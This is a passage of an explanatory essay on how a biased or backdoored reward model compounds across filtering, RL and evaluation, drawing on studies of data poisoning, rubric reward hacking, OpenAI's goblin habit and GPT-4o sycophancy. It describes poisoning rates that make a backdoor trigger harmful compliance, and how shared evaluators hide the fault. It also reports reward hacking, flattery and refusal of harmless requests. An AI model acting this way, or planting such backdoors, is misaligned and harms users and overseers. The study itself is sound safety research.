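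Developers usually choose the reference that allows compounding. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) explains that the reference is normally the supervised fine-tuned model, which is also where reinforcement learning starts. If a reward model selected the fine-tuning data, the reference already reflects that selection. In *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0*, the second stage of reinforcement learning starts from the model trained on filtered answers, so under the usual arrangement that model would also be the reference.

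Other pipelines are harder to classify. Meta applied PPO to Llama 2-Chat after rejection-sampling fine-tuning and penalised drift from the "original policy", which could mean the model fine-tuned on the filtered samples or an earlier one. Lambert observes that developers have published little about how they choose a reward model for rejection sampling or when in training they do this step.

Some teams have dropped the KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) gives GLM-4.5 and Olmo as recent examples for tasks with rule-based rewards, while Kimi's developers kept the penalty for stability. Without a penalty, the result depends on where training starts and when it stops, and a biased filter means the model already produces more of the feature when training starts.

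### Moving the reference during training

A filter isn't the only way to build a bias into the reference. In a method called reference resets, developers periodically replace the reference with the current policy. Each round then multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again:

$$\pi_1 \propto \pi_0\, e^{r/\beta}, \qquad \pi_2 \propto \pi_1\, e^{r/\beta} \propto \pi_0\, e^{2r/\beta}$$

Ackermann and colleagues show that i rounds produce the same best policy as one round with a penalty of β/i. In the brand example, with β = 0.5 and no filtering, mentions would rise from 2% to 52.7% after two rounds and to 89.2% after three.

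Resets can still improve a policy. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and treated a larger reward model's scores as true quality. By that measure, a 1-billion-parameter policy beat the dataset's own summaries 78.1% of the time with resets and 62.2% without them. Resets also helped two of the three other models they tested and made almost no difference to the third. In the one model where they tried lowering β with a fixed reference, it didn't work as well as resets, even though the formula treats the two as equivalent.

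Their explanation is that resets lead training towards regions where small changes to the policy barely change its reward, and that the reward model tends to be more accurate there. They warn that the reward could also be consistently wrong in such a region. A bonus for any mention of a brand might create that kind of region, so their results are less reassuring about a poisoned bias than about scattered errors.

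Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found that a policy that overoptimises its reward model in one round can have trouble recovering in later rounds. They ran four rounds of PPO on a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, they collected new preference labels from a much larger reward model, used in place of human labellers, and trained a new reward model. Restarting each round from the original fine-tuned policy was the most robust choice. When they continued from the latest policy, it exploited the reward model's errors again in the second round, and its average true score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth.

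Starting each round partway between the previous starting point and the latest policy gave steady improvement on average, but didn't rescue the runs that had gone most badly wrong. These policies all had a new reward model each round. Recovery would presumably be harder in a pipeline that keeps using the same flawed reward model, since later rounds would still reward the original error.

### A second stage that added little

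An early OpenAI experiment appears to count against compounding. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web. After fine-tuning the models on human demonstrations, they used a reward model both to select the best of several answers at inference time and to supply the reward for PPO.

With the largest model, people preferred the best of 64 answers to the fine-tuned model's ordinary answer 68% of the time, and the PPO-trained model's answer to that same ordinary answer 58% of the time. If the two gains had added up on the Bradley-Terry scale, people would have preferred best-of-64 selection with PPO to selection alone about 58% of the time. But PPO added no significant benefit to selection, and the team left it out of its main models.

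Nakano and colleagues suggest that this may have happened because both methods optimise against the same reward model, which is easy to over-optimise. They also point out that PPO makes a policy's answers less varied, which gives the selection step less to choose from. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

It also doesn't rule out that biases compound. People judged the overall quality of the answers, but nobody measured how often the answers contained a feature the reward model overrated. Such a feature could have become more common while quality stayed the same. In the simplest brand example, after reinforcement learning and best-of-32 selection, 98.9% of answers would mention the brand, even if people thought those answers were no better.

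The setup differs from a training filter in other ways. WebGPT selected answers after PPO and didn't train on them. The KL reference model was trained on human demonstrations, which the reward model hadn't selected.

### Poisoning one stage or both

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. They poisoned the fine-tuning data, the preference data or both with a trigger phrase meant to make a model comply with harmful requests. They tested Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

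The fine-tuning set contained 24,500 examples, including 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of those refusals (2%) was enough to make the fine-tuned models comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Without the trigger, they almost never complied.

Training then continued with either PPO or DPO, which learns directly from preference pairs. PPO used the poisoned fine-tuned model as its KL reference. After PPO with a clean reward model, compliance on triggered requests fell to nearly zero, and clean DPO had the same effect, although the reasoning above might suggest that the backdoor would survive.

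The result is compatible with the formula, because a clean reward model trained on harmlessness data gives harmful replies low scores. PPO in this experiment used β = 0.3. If refusals scored 2 points higher than harmful replies, the formula would divide the odds of a harmful reply by about 790, lowering a 90% rate to about 1%. A clean reward model whose scores don't depend on a brand would not lower the odds of replies that mention it.

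The formula is only a partial explanation, because it describes the best policy for each training prompt, and with clean preference data those prompts presumably didn't include the trigger. The policy seems to have generalised its refusals from ordinary harmful requests to triggered ones.

Poisoning only the reward model didn't work with PPO either, even with 5% of the preference pairs altered, but poisoning both stages did. In tests on Llama that varied both poisoning rates, a clean reward model scored replies to triggered requests clearly lower than other replies only when both stages were poisoned. With 5% of the preference pairs altered, poisoning just 0.5% of the refusal examples was enough. The smallest Qwen model was an exception and resisted the attack even with 10% of the preference pairs altered.

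DPO didn't need help from the earlier stage in the same way. These are some of the results for the smallest Qwen model:

| Refusal examples poisoned | Preference pairs poisoned | Harmful compliance with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that an attacker with a fixed budget does better by splitting it between the stages. The comparison is rough because the percentages refer to datasets of different sizes. The last row shows that an attack with a larger total can do worse if too little of it goes into the preference data.

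### When the two stages share a bias

In the main experiments, both stages had the same trigger. The researchers also tried giving each stage its own trigger, to simulate two attackers unaware of each other. In the PPO pipeline, the fine-tuning trigger then had no measurable effect on the final policy's scores, and the reward model's trigger had almost none.

Two separate reward models could both be biased, but one bias can build on the other only if both favour the same feature. A single model used as both filter and reward meets this condition because it brings the same biases to both roles.

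A clean training stage between the poisoned data and the poisoned reward model can also keep the backdoor from persisting. In a three-stage version, the researchers poisoned the fine-tuning data, ran clean DPO, and then ran PPO with a poisoned reward model. Clean DPO largely suppressed the backdoor, and PPO with the poisoned reward model didn't restore it. When they poisoned the DPO stage instead of the fine-tuning stage, the backdoor persisted through PPO.

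Sanderson and colleagues say that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor without eliminating it. Their two-stage runs can't establish this, because the policies that kept the backdoor never went through clean training. The three-stage run better tests whether a suppressed backdoor can return, and the backdoor did not return in that run.

None of these runs included a reward-model filter. The researchers added the poisoned examples to the fine-tuning data themselves, so the experiment shows how two poisoned stages interact but not how one reward model would poison the first stage.

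### How the goblins spread

The growing use of the word "goblin" by OpenAI's models is the best-documented case of an accidental bias that passed between reward and training data. The first clear sign came in November 2025, when the company found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

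After GPT-5.4, employees and users noticed a larger increase. A second investigation led to the reward for the "Nerdy" personality.

The team used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained the creature words with outputs from the same tasks that didn't. The Nerdy reward stood out because it gave higher scores to outputs with those words in most of the datasets.

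The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy instructions, and OpenAI describes a loop that could have helped to carry it there:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded outputs contain creature words.
3. The policy uses those words more often.
4. Developers reuse some of the policy's outputs as fine-tuning data.
5. The next model becomes more likely to use the words.

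OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never launched with that personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress the mentions.

This loop starts with reward training, whereas the worked example started with a filter. The order matters less once the loop repeats. If a new model learns from the old policy's outputs and then becomes the reference for more training with the same reward, each generation multiplies the odds again, as with reference resets. This would happen even if developers did not filter the outputs.

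It is unclear how much of the spread came from this reuse. The creature words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data show that the habit had reached the data, but OpenAI hasn't reported comparing models trained with and without those examples. Reinforcement learning could also have directly spread the habit beyond the Nerdy instructions, and GPT-5.5 itself might have received some of the faulty reward before the team removed it.

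OpenAI also doesn't report using one reward model for all three jobs. It identifies the Nerdy reward as a training signal, but doesn't say that it used this reward to select the outputs for fine-tuning or to evaluate the finished models.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to compare a pipeline that uses one poisoned reward model for training, filtering and evaluation with a matched pipeline that uses separate reward models, so no one has directly measured how much damage sharing the model adds.

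The brand promotion study by Baumgärtner and colleagues comes closest to using one model as both filter and reward. One poisoned reward model selected the training data in three successive rounds, but the study didn't test PPO or any other algorithm that updates the policy directly from the scores. The researchers expect such algorithms to be vulnerable too, because the reward rose throughout training. The evaluator was a separate model, PaLM 2, which judged the tone of the brand mentions and was 90.2% accurate in a manual check of 480 samples.

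*Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) uses the same metric to filter training data and to evaluate machine translation systems. Systems trained on data the metric had selected scored higher on that metric. The experiment filtered the data with ordinary metrics and did not use reinforcement learning.

A useful first experiment would need only four training runs from the same original policy. Researchers would combine a clean or poisoned filter with a clean or poisoned reward in reinforcement learning, using the filtered model as the reference each time. They could then count brand mentions in the responses directly, so that no reward model would influence the measurement. With a bonus of two standard deviations, the calculations above predict these rates:

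| Filter | Reward in reinforcement learning | Predicted brand mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 2% |
| Poisoned | Clean | 10% |
| Clean | Poisoned | 13% |
| Poisoned | Poisoned | 45% |

Repeating the runs with the original model as the reference would test the other condition. If training came close to the optimum, the last two rows should then both show about 13%. Any remaining gap would show how much the filter's head start matters in a run of realistic length.

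The feature would have to be unrelated to quality, because otherwise separate reward models might favour it for legitimate reasons. In the experiment by Hahm and colleagues, the word "AI" appeared mainly in the better answers, so any two good judges would have selected those answers, and replacing one judge with the other would have changed little.

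## Why the same model scores the corruption as improvement

In the simplest example of the previous section, filtering and reinforcement learning with one poisoned reward model raised brand mentions from 2% of responses to 87%. Suppose the developers now use that reward model to compare the finished policy with the original. The average score changes by

$$\Delta\,\text{score} = \Delta\,\text{quality} + b \times \Delta\,\text{share of responses with the brand}$$

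All responses in that example are equally good and the bonus b is 1, so the reported gain is 0 + 1 × (0.87 − 0.02) = 0.85, although quality hasn't changed. If the developers measure a win rate instead and count ties as half a win, the trained policy scores 92.5% against the original, whereas an unbiased judge would give it 50%.

The score can also rise while quality falls. Suppose each brand mention makes a response 0.5 points worse, as in the first section. The same training then raises mentions to about 71%. True quality falls by about 0.35 points while the reported score rises by about the same amount.

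A larger test set doesn't correct the error, because adding prompts only makes the wrong estimate more precise. With 1,000 test prompts, the standard error of the 0.85 gain is already about 0.01. Switching to new prompts doesn't help either, because the bonus applies to any prompt. If the developers also use these scores to choose a checkpoint, they will tend to keep the one that mentions the brand most often.

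### Lucky winners and shared biases

Even a reward model with no systematic bias overrates the responses it selects. Suppose that true quality and noise each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 32 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning response scores about 2.9. Since quality and noise contribute equally to the differences between scores, only half of that is quality:

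$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}\, s = \frac{s}{2}$$

The highest-scoring response has a true quality of about 1.5, roughly half its score. The other half is error, because selecting the highest score usually picks a response that the reward model happened to overrate.

Scoring the winner with a second scorer whose noise is independent removes this selection error on average. Scoring it again with the original reward model usually returns the same number. An LLM judge whose answers vary from run to run would give a somewhat different score, but would repeat any consistent misjudgement of that response.

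A bonus for brand mentions behaves differently, because what matters is whether the second scorer has the bonus too:

| Evaluator | Best of 32 (truly worth 1.5) | Policy with 87% brand mentions (true gain 0) |
|---|---|---|
| The same reward model | 2.9 | 0.85 |
| A second one with independent noise and the same bonus | 1.5 | 0.85 |
| A second one with independent noise and no bonus | 1.5 | 0 |

The middle row is the easiest to overlook. If a team rescores its results with a second model and the best-of-32 score drops from 2.9 to 1.5, it has good evidence that it removed selection error, but no evidence about biases that the two models share.

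Human evaluators can share a bias with the training signal too. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers often judge a reward model by training a policy with it and asking people whether they approve of the results. The reward model also learned to predict human approval, so failures in training and evaluation will be correlated. Gehrmann wants research on reward models and on evaluation metrics to share methods, but argues that Goodhart's law prevents reward models and metrics from replacing each other.

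### New questions, same judge

In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) used one judge for training, checkpoint selection and testing. They made about 100,000 questions from scientific and technical documents, each with a source passage and a rubric of 5 to 10 weighted criteria. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, received only the question. The judge, GPT-OSS-20B, also received the passage and the rubric, and its scores were the GRPO reward.

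The team set aside 15% of the questions for validation and 15% for testing. GPT-OSS-20B also scored the answers to these questions. The original model earned 26.1% of the available marks, a version fine-tuned on answers from the same documents earned 41.8%, and the policy trained by reinforcement learning earned 71.7%.

The policy's score on held-out questions shows that it hadn't just memorised answers to its training questions. But GPT-OSS-20B was the judge in both training and testing, so any general habit that raised the policy's scores in training would have raised them in the test too. Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that the held-out score "does not by itself rule out judge-specific reward hacking". They had no measurements of how well the judge agreed with people or with other judges.

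They did take precautions. The judge ran at a low temperature to make its marks more consistent, answers earned zero if the judge's output was malformed, and the source passage helped it to catch unsupported claims. Splitting the grade into criteria also reduces random error. If a rubric has M equally weighted criteria and the judge's errors on them are independent, the variance of the total error is

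$$\text{Var} = \frac{\tau^2}{M}$$

where τ² is the variance of the error on one criterion. With eight criteria, the typical error shrinks to about 35% of its size on a single criterion. As the paper notes, this doesn't work for systematic or correlated errors. If a confident tone adds 0.1 to the mark on every criterion, it adds 0.1 to the average however many criteria there are.

The best evidence of real improvement comes from four outside benchmarks with known answers:

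| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 84.5% | 85.4% |
| MATH (competition maths) | 50.1% | 52.9% |
| GPQA Main (graduate-level science) | 25.2% | 33.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (its hardest questions) | 24.2% | 32.3% |

All four scores went up, and none of them depends on a judge's preferences. However, GPQA questions have four options, so the original model scored no better than guessing, and some of the gain could come from following the answer format more reliably. The results also come from a single training run. They make it unlikely that the policy learned only how to get high scores from its judge, but they don't show how much of the 45.6-point gain on the rubrics was real.

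A second judge can give a rough idea of how much of a measured gain comes from using the same model for training and evaluation. In a test of *Autorubric*, a framework for rubric-based grading, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) first used one model as both training judge and evaluator and measured a gain of 0.039. Under an independent judge, the gain was 0.023. They also generated new responses for the second evaluation, so the change of judge may not explain the whole difference.

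In a more extreme case, the training judge's scores became useless. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality. They trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9, then trained policies with those judges. When the small judges scored without reasoning first, most policies eventually reached the maximum of 9 on held-out prompts. The larger model's scores for the same policies rose at first and then fell sharply. A bigger training judge delayed the fall but didn't prevent it.

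Those small judges had looked accurate beforehand. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, scored 87.8 on a measure of agreement with gpt-oss-120b where 100 is perfect. When the small judges instead learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and reasoned before scoring, the policies trained with them also earned high scores from gpt-oss-120b. But the researchers read one such policy's answers and found that it refused harmless requests and presented the refusals as correct.

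### A training judge against a panel

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues tracked how a training judge's marks diverged from those of outside judges during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. The training judge marked each criterion as met or not met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

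The team trained once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. For evaluation only, it used a panel of three models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The panel used the same rubrics and grading instructions as the training judge, so any difference in scores came from the judges themselves.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers graded the policy's answers to 300 test prompts in each field. When the training judge marked a criterion as met for the first time since the previous check, they counted this new credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it. The table shows the share of new credits that were wrong, weighted by each criterion's importance. Agreement is measured against the panel's majority vote on the model's answers before training.

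| Training judge | Field | Agreement with panel | Wrong new credits during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, no panel member could see improvement in most of what that judge counted as new progress. For larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate in medicine also began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

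The rise can happen even if the policy doesn't keep finding new ways to exploit the judge. A policy meets the easy criteria first, so as real improvements run out, mistakes make up more of the remaining new credits. A judge that scores borderline answers inconsistently can also give a "new" credit when quality hasn't changed. Either way, the training judge's score becomes a worse guide to progress as training continues.

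Most of the mistakes were of three kinds. Of 53,447 credits given wrongly, 36% went to answers that met only part of a criterion, 35% to answers that only implied something they had to state, and 29% to answers on roughly the right topic that missed the specific point. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions.

### When to stop training

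In all four runs, the training judge's score peaked at the last checkpoint or within 25 steps of it. Developers who relied on that score would have seen no reason to stop training.

With the weak judge, the panel's scores peaked much earlier. In medicine they rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. With the strong judge, the panel's scores also peaked near the end, so developers relying on the training judge would have chosen a reasonable checkpoint.

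The late decline was fairly small. The panel scored the final policy trained with the weak judge about 0.02 below the best checkpoint and still much higher than the original model. The training judge's scores were more misleading about how much the policy had improved than about which checkpoint to keep.

Results were similar on HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by doctors. With GPT-4.1 grading the answers, the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316.

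The panel can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues measured the judges' agreement with medical and science experts on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B scored just over 80 in both fields, no worse than the panel, so some of the 15–28% of its new credits that the panel rejected may have been correct. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The evidence that the weak judge was misleading is therefore stronger than the evidence about the strong judge's remaining errors.

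### Taking the rubric away

The panel and the training judge made different errors but used the same rubrics. If the rubrics overrate some feature, both will overrate it, like the two scorers with the same bonus in the earlier table.

To test for this, the researchers had the three panel models compare the original model's medical answers with those of the policy trained with the strong judge. The panel chose the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubrics, but chose the original model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't.

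The average ratings without rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7, suggest why:

| | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer answers met more criteria but also contained more false claims.

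These comparisons may exaggerate the loss. When judging without rubrics, the models had instructions to pay special attention to factual errors and to rate a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. That is a sensible standard for medical advice, but it favours the original model's shorter answers. The researchers also didn't have people compare the two sets of answers.

A stronger training judge reduced the loss in quality. Overall quality without rubrics fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science with the weak judge, compared with 0.95 and 0.31 with the strong one. But even in the best case, science with the strong judge, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons on overall quality.

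An outside benchmark can share this bias. HealthBench scores rose by nearly half when the team trained with the strong judge, yet the panel's overall ratings of answers to HealthBench prompts, made without rubrics, fell from 4.64 to 4.41. About 76% of HealthBench's weight is on including things, which is less than in the training rubrics but still most of the weight. Its doctors and graders had no part in the training, so the most likely explanation is that two independently written sets of rubrics have the same weakness.

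### A check without an outside judge

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a measure they call the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy and the rubrics. It compares how the policy writes with and without the rubric in front of it:

1. Add the rubric to the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts.
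2. Calculate how probable the policy finds each answer when it can see the rubric.
3. Calculate how probable it finds the same answer when it sees only the prompt.
4. Subtract the first figure from the second, using the average log-probability per token, and average over all the answers.

The result is normally negative because the answers are more probable with the rubric than without it. It moves toward zero as the policy learns to write the same kind of answer without the rubric as it would with it.

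Answers written with the rubric in view are a demanding target. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel scored them between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training, while answers written without the rubric never scored above 0.38. Even the original model scored 0.75 when it could see the rubric, so it already had most of the ability that training was meant to bring out.

The gap's correlation with the panel's scores was between 0.91 and 0.97 across the four runs, and it peaked within 100 steps of them each time. With the weak judge, the gap therefore gave developers a reason to stop training, which the training judge's score never did.

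The gap measures progress toward the rubric. It can reveal that a judge is applying the rubric badly, but it isn't designed to reveal that the rubric leaves something out. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept improving to the end, while the panel without rubrics came to prefer the original model. Each result comes from one training run, and nobody in the study tested the gap on a deliberately poisoned judge.

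### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. ChatGPT flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, but they can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

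Before the release, the company tested the new model on a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions in normal use. It judged the model by thumbs ratings, users' preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. So the test relied partly on the same kind of feedback as the new reward. If users tend to give a thumbs-up to flattery, a model trained on their ratings becomes more flattering, and its ratings in the test go up. Testing it on more users would have measured the same preference more precisely.

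The overlap explains only part of what went wrong. OpenAI also ran offline evaluations of maths, coding, personality and general usefulness, and doesn't say that these used the thumbs ratings. Their results generally looked good too, but none of them specifically measured sycophancy. That omission was the fault here, and it could have happened with completely independent evaluators.

Expert testing, the check least similar to the training signal, came closest to finding the problem. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who knew its written guidelines for model behaviour well, said the model felt slightly off. They didn't identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable numbers. It released the model and later called that decision wrong.

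OpenAI doesn't report using one reward model to both train and evaluate GPT-4o. The connection was looser, in that a reward and a test drew on the same source of approval. User feedback can still help find such faults. Feedback after the release was among the signals that convinced OpenAI within two days that something was wrong, although the company doesn't say whether that feedback came from ratings, written complaints or both.

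### Faults that no test prompt brings out

Replacing the evaluator fixes a shared bias only if the test elicits the behaviour. If no test prompt contains a backdoor's trigger, the policy behaves normally throughout the test, and a panel of honest human experts would miss the fault just as the poisoned reward model would.

Testing on real users' prompts is unlikely to reveal the corruption. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, a random test set of 1,000 has only a 9.5% chance of including even one. If it does include one, and a clean evaluator scores the harmful reply 5 points lower than a safe one, the average score would fall by 0.005, which nobody would notice. If the poisoned reward model were the evaluator, the average would rise slightly instead.

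Test scores therefore reveal a triggered backdoor only when a prompt sets it off and the scorer lacks the bias. Rando and Tramèr met both conditions, but developers who don't know the trigger could keep changing evaluators and still not find the backdoor.

An ordinary product setting can act as a trigger, as it did with the goblins in ChatGPT. OpenAI found that two-thirds of the goblin mentions were in responses to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for only one response in 40. A test set of 1,000 prompts drawn from normal traffic would have included about 25 with that setting, and a test that used only the default personality would have included none. Adding more prompts with the Nerdy instructions would have brought out the habit. But if the Nerdy reward had also scored those responses, the goblins would probably have looked like an improvement, because that reward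 gave higher scores to responses with creature words.

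## How different a second evaluator must be

A second evaluator can expose an inflated score only if it doesn't share the mistakes that inflated the score. Developers can't test for this directly when they don't know what the mistakes are, so they try to make shared mistakes unlikely, for example by training the second evaluator on different data, building it from a different base model, or using a program that checks the result instead of a model. Some of these changes help much more than others.

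### Two reward models from one dataset

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test at Anthropic in which two reward models differed only in their training data. The researchers split a set of human preferences at random into two halves and trained a reward model on each. One model supplied the reward in reinforcement learning, and the other only scored the resulting policies. Their scores agreed well for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training gave the policy higher average scores than the other model. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

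A random split is good at catching chance errors. If a few careless labels in one half favour an odd phrase, the policy can learn to exploit them, but the reward model trained on the other half is unlikely to reward that phrase. A random split doesn't catch a bias present in both halves. A bonus for brand mentions would raise both scores equally, so mentions could rise from 2% to 87%, as in the earlier example, without opening a gap between the scores.

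Poisoned data usually ends up in both halves. In Rando and Tramèr's smallest attack, 212 altered conversations made up 0.5% of the data. A random split would put about 106 of them in each half, give or take 7, so each half would still be about 0.5% poisoned. Both reward models would probably learn the same bias, and developers could mistake their agreement for confirmation.

Splitting by annotator would work better against a single malicious annotator, because all the altered labels would fall in one half. It wouldn't help with a preference that most annotators share, such as one for long answers.

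### Related metrics rise together

Machine translation offers a broader test because the field has many automatic metrics. The older ones, such as BLEU and chrF, count the words or characters that a translation shares with a human reference. Newer neural metrics, such as COMET, BLEURT and MetricX, are trained models, and most have similar designs and training data. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* uses the term "metric interference" for cases in which a metric, or a closely related one, influences a system and then evaluates it.

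The researchers first looked at filtering. They fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on 80,000 examples from a pool of 10 million. They trained one version on a random sample and three others on the examples that a particular metric scored highest. The table gives some of the results for English to Chinese, where the effects were clearest.

| Data chosen by | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) | BLEURT | chrF |
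|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 67.8 | 69.5 | 3.93 | 59.7 | 24.4 |
| CometKiwi | 73.0 | 73.2 | 2.59 | 62.7 | 26.6 |
| xCOMET | 68.5 | 74.8 | 3.30 | 59.1 | 26.1 |
| MetricX | 72.1 | 73.8 | 2.44 | 61.9 | 24.0 |

CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX each gave the best score to the system trained on their own selection. Closely related metrics also favored that system. COMET, for instance, ranked the system trained on CometKiwi's selection first.

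Much of the improvement still looks real. The researchers scored each system with nine metrics, and the filtered data beat the random sample in 25 of the 27 comparisons. CometKiwi's selection raised even BLEU by about 4.5 points. A team that used CometKiwi both to filter and to evaluate would therefore have been right that filtering helped, but it couldn't have relied on CometKiwi's scores to measure how much, or to tell whether another filter would have been better. CometKiwi's selection also scored highest on BLEU, chrF and BLEURT, which weren't used for filtering, and this is some evidence in its favour.

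Interference was stronger when a metric chose the outputs themselves. A 7-billion-parameter translation model wrote 20 candidates for each sentence, and a metric picked one. This changed the scores as follows, compared with the model's ordinary output:

| Candidates chosen by | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | xCOMET | BLEU | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | +1.16 | −0.34 | +0.72 | +1.27 | −4.25 | −3.48 |
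| BLEURT | −0.16 | +1.44 | +0.42 | +1.10 | −5.32 | −4.32 |

Here COMET scores fell slightly when BLEURT was used to choose the translations, and BLEURT scores fell slightly when COMET was used, while scores on the other neural metrics rose. On the remaining three language pairs, all the neural metrics agreed. The fall in BLEU and chrF doesn't prove that the translations got worse, since a good translation can use different words from the reference.

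As a baseline for ordinary improvement, the researchers compared the 7-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter version, using no metric to choose the outputs. COMET and chrF scores moved in the same direction for more than 70% of sentences. When the researchers chose outputs with COMET, that share was about 63%, and for roughly a third of sentences COMET rose while chrF fell. Sentences with unchanged chrF scores still gained almost 2 COMET points on average. Choosing outputs with BLEURT inflated COMET scores in a similar way, though less strongly. The two metrics' scores for individual sentences had a correlation of 0.75.

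Comparison with human ratings revealed the same distortion at a 2024 translation competition. A system that chose its outputs with COMET came first in all 11 language pairs on the automatic metrics, but not in the human ratings. The organisers' automatic ranking left out COMET itself and combined MetricX with a version of CometKiwi, but this didn't solve the problem.

LLM judges behaved much like neural metrics. When Prometheus 2 or InstructScore chose the translations, that judge's own score went up, while COMET and chrF scores went down. Each judge's choices also slightly raised the other judge's score, so a team using one to check the other would have seen a small improvement.

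### Correcting a compromised metric

The researchers then tried to repair COMET's scores instead of replacing COMET. Their method, MINTADJUST, has three steps:

1. Collect translations from a system that COMET hasn't influenced, and score them with COMET and several other metrics.
2. Train a small statistical model to predict COMET's score for a translation from the other metrics' scores.
3. For the system that COMET did influence, use the predicted score in place of the real one.

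This needs no human ratings. The table shows how well it and single metrics agree with human rankings on the competition data, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Every comparison includes the system that chose its outputs with COMET.

| Evaluator | All comparisons | Comparisons with other strong systems |
|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| CometKiwi | 0.822 | 0.648 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
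| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.828 | 0.685 |

MINTADJUST barely improved on COMET over all comparisons and did slightly better among strong systems. Its best variant reached 0.866 over all comparisons, but that was the highest of 18 combinations tried on the same test data.

More surprisingly, the other rows show that switching from COMET to another neural metric made the rankings slightly worse, even though COMET was the compromised metric. Switching to chrF, which works quite differently, made them much worse, since an evaluator's independence is of little use if it doesn't measure translation quality well.

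MINTADJUST could remove a bonus that only the compromised metric gives. If the other metrics give it too, their inflated scores go into the prediction and inflate the corrected score.

### Nine judges and about two votes

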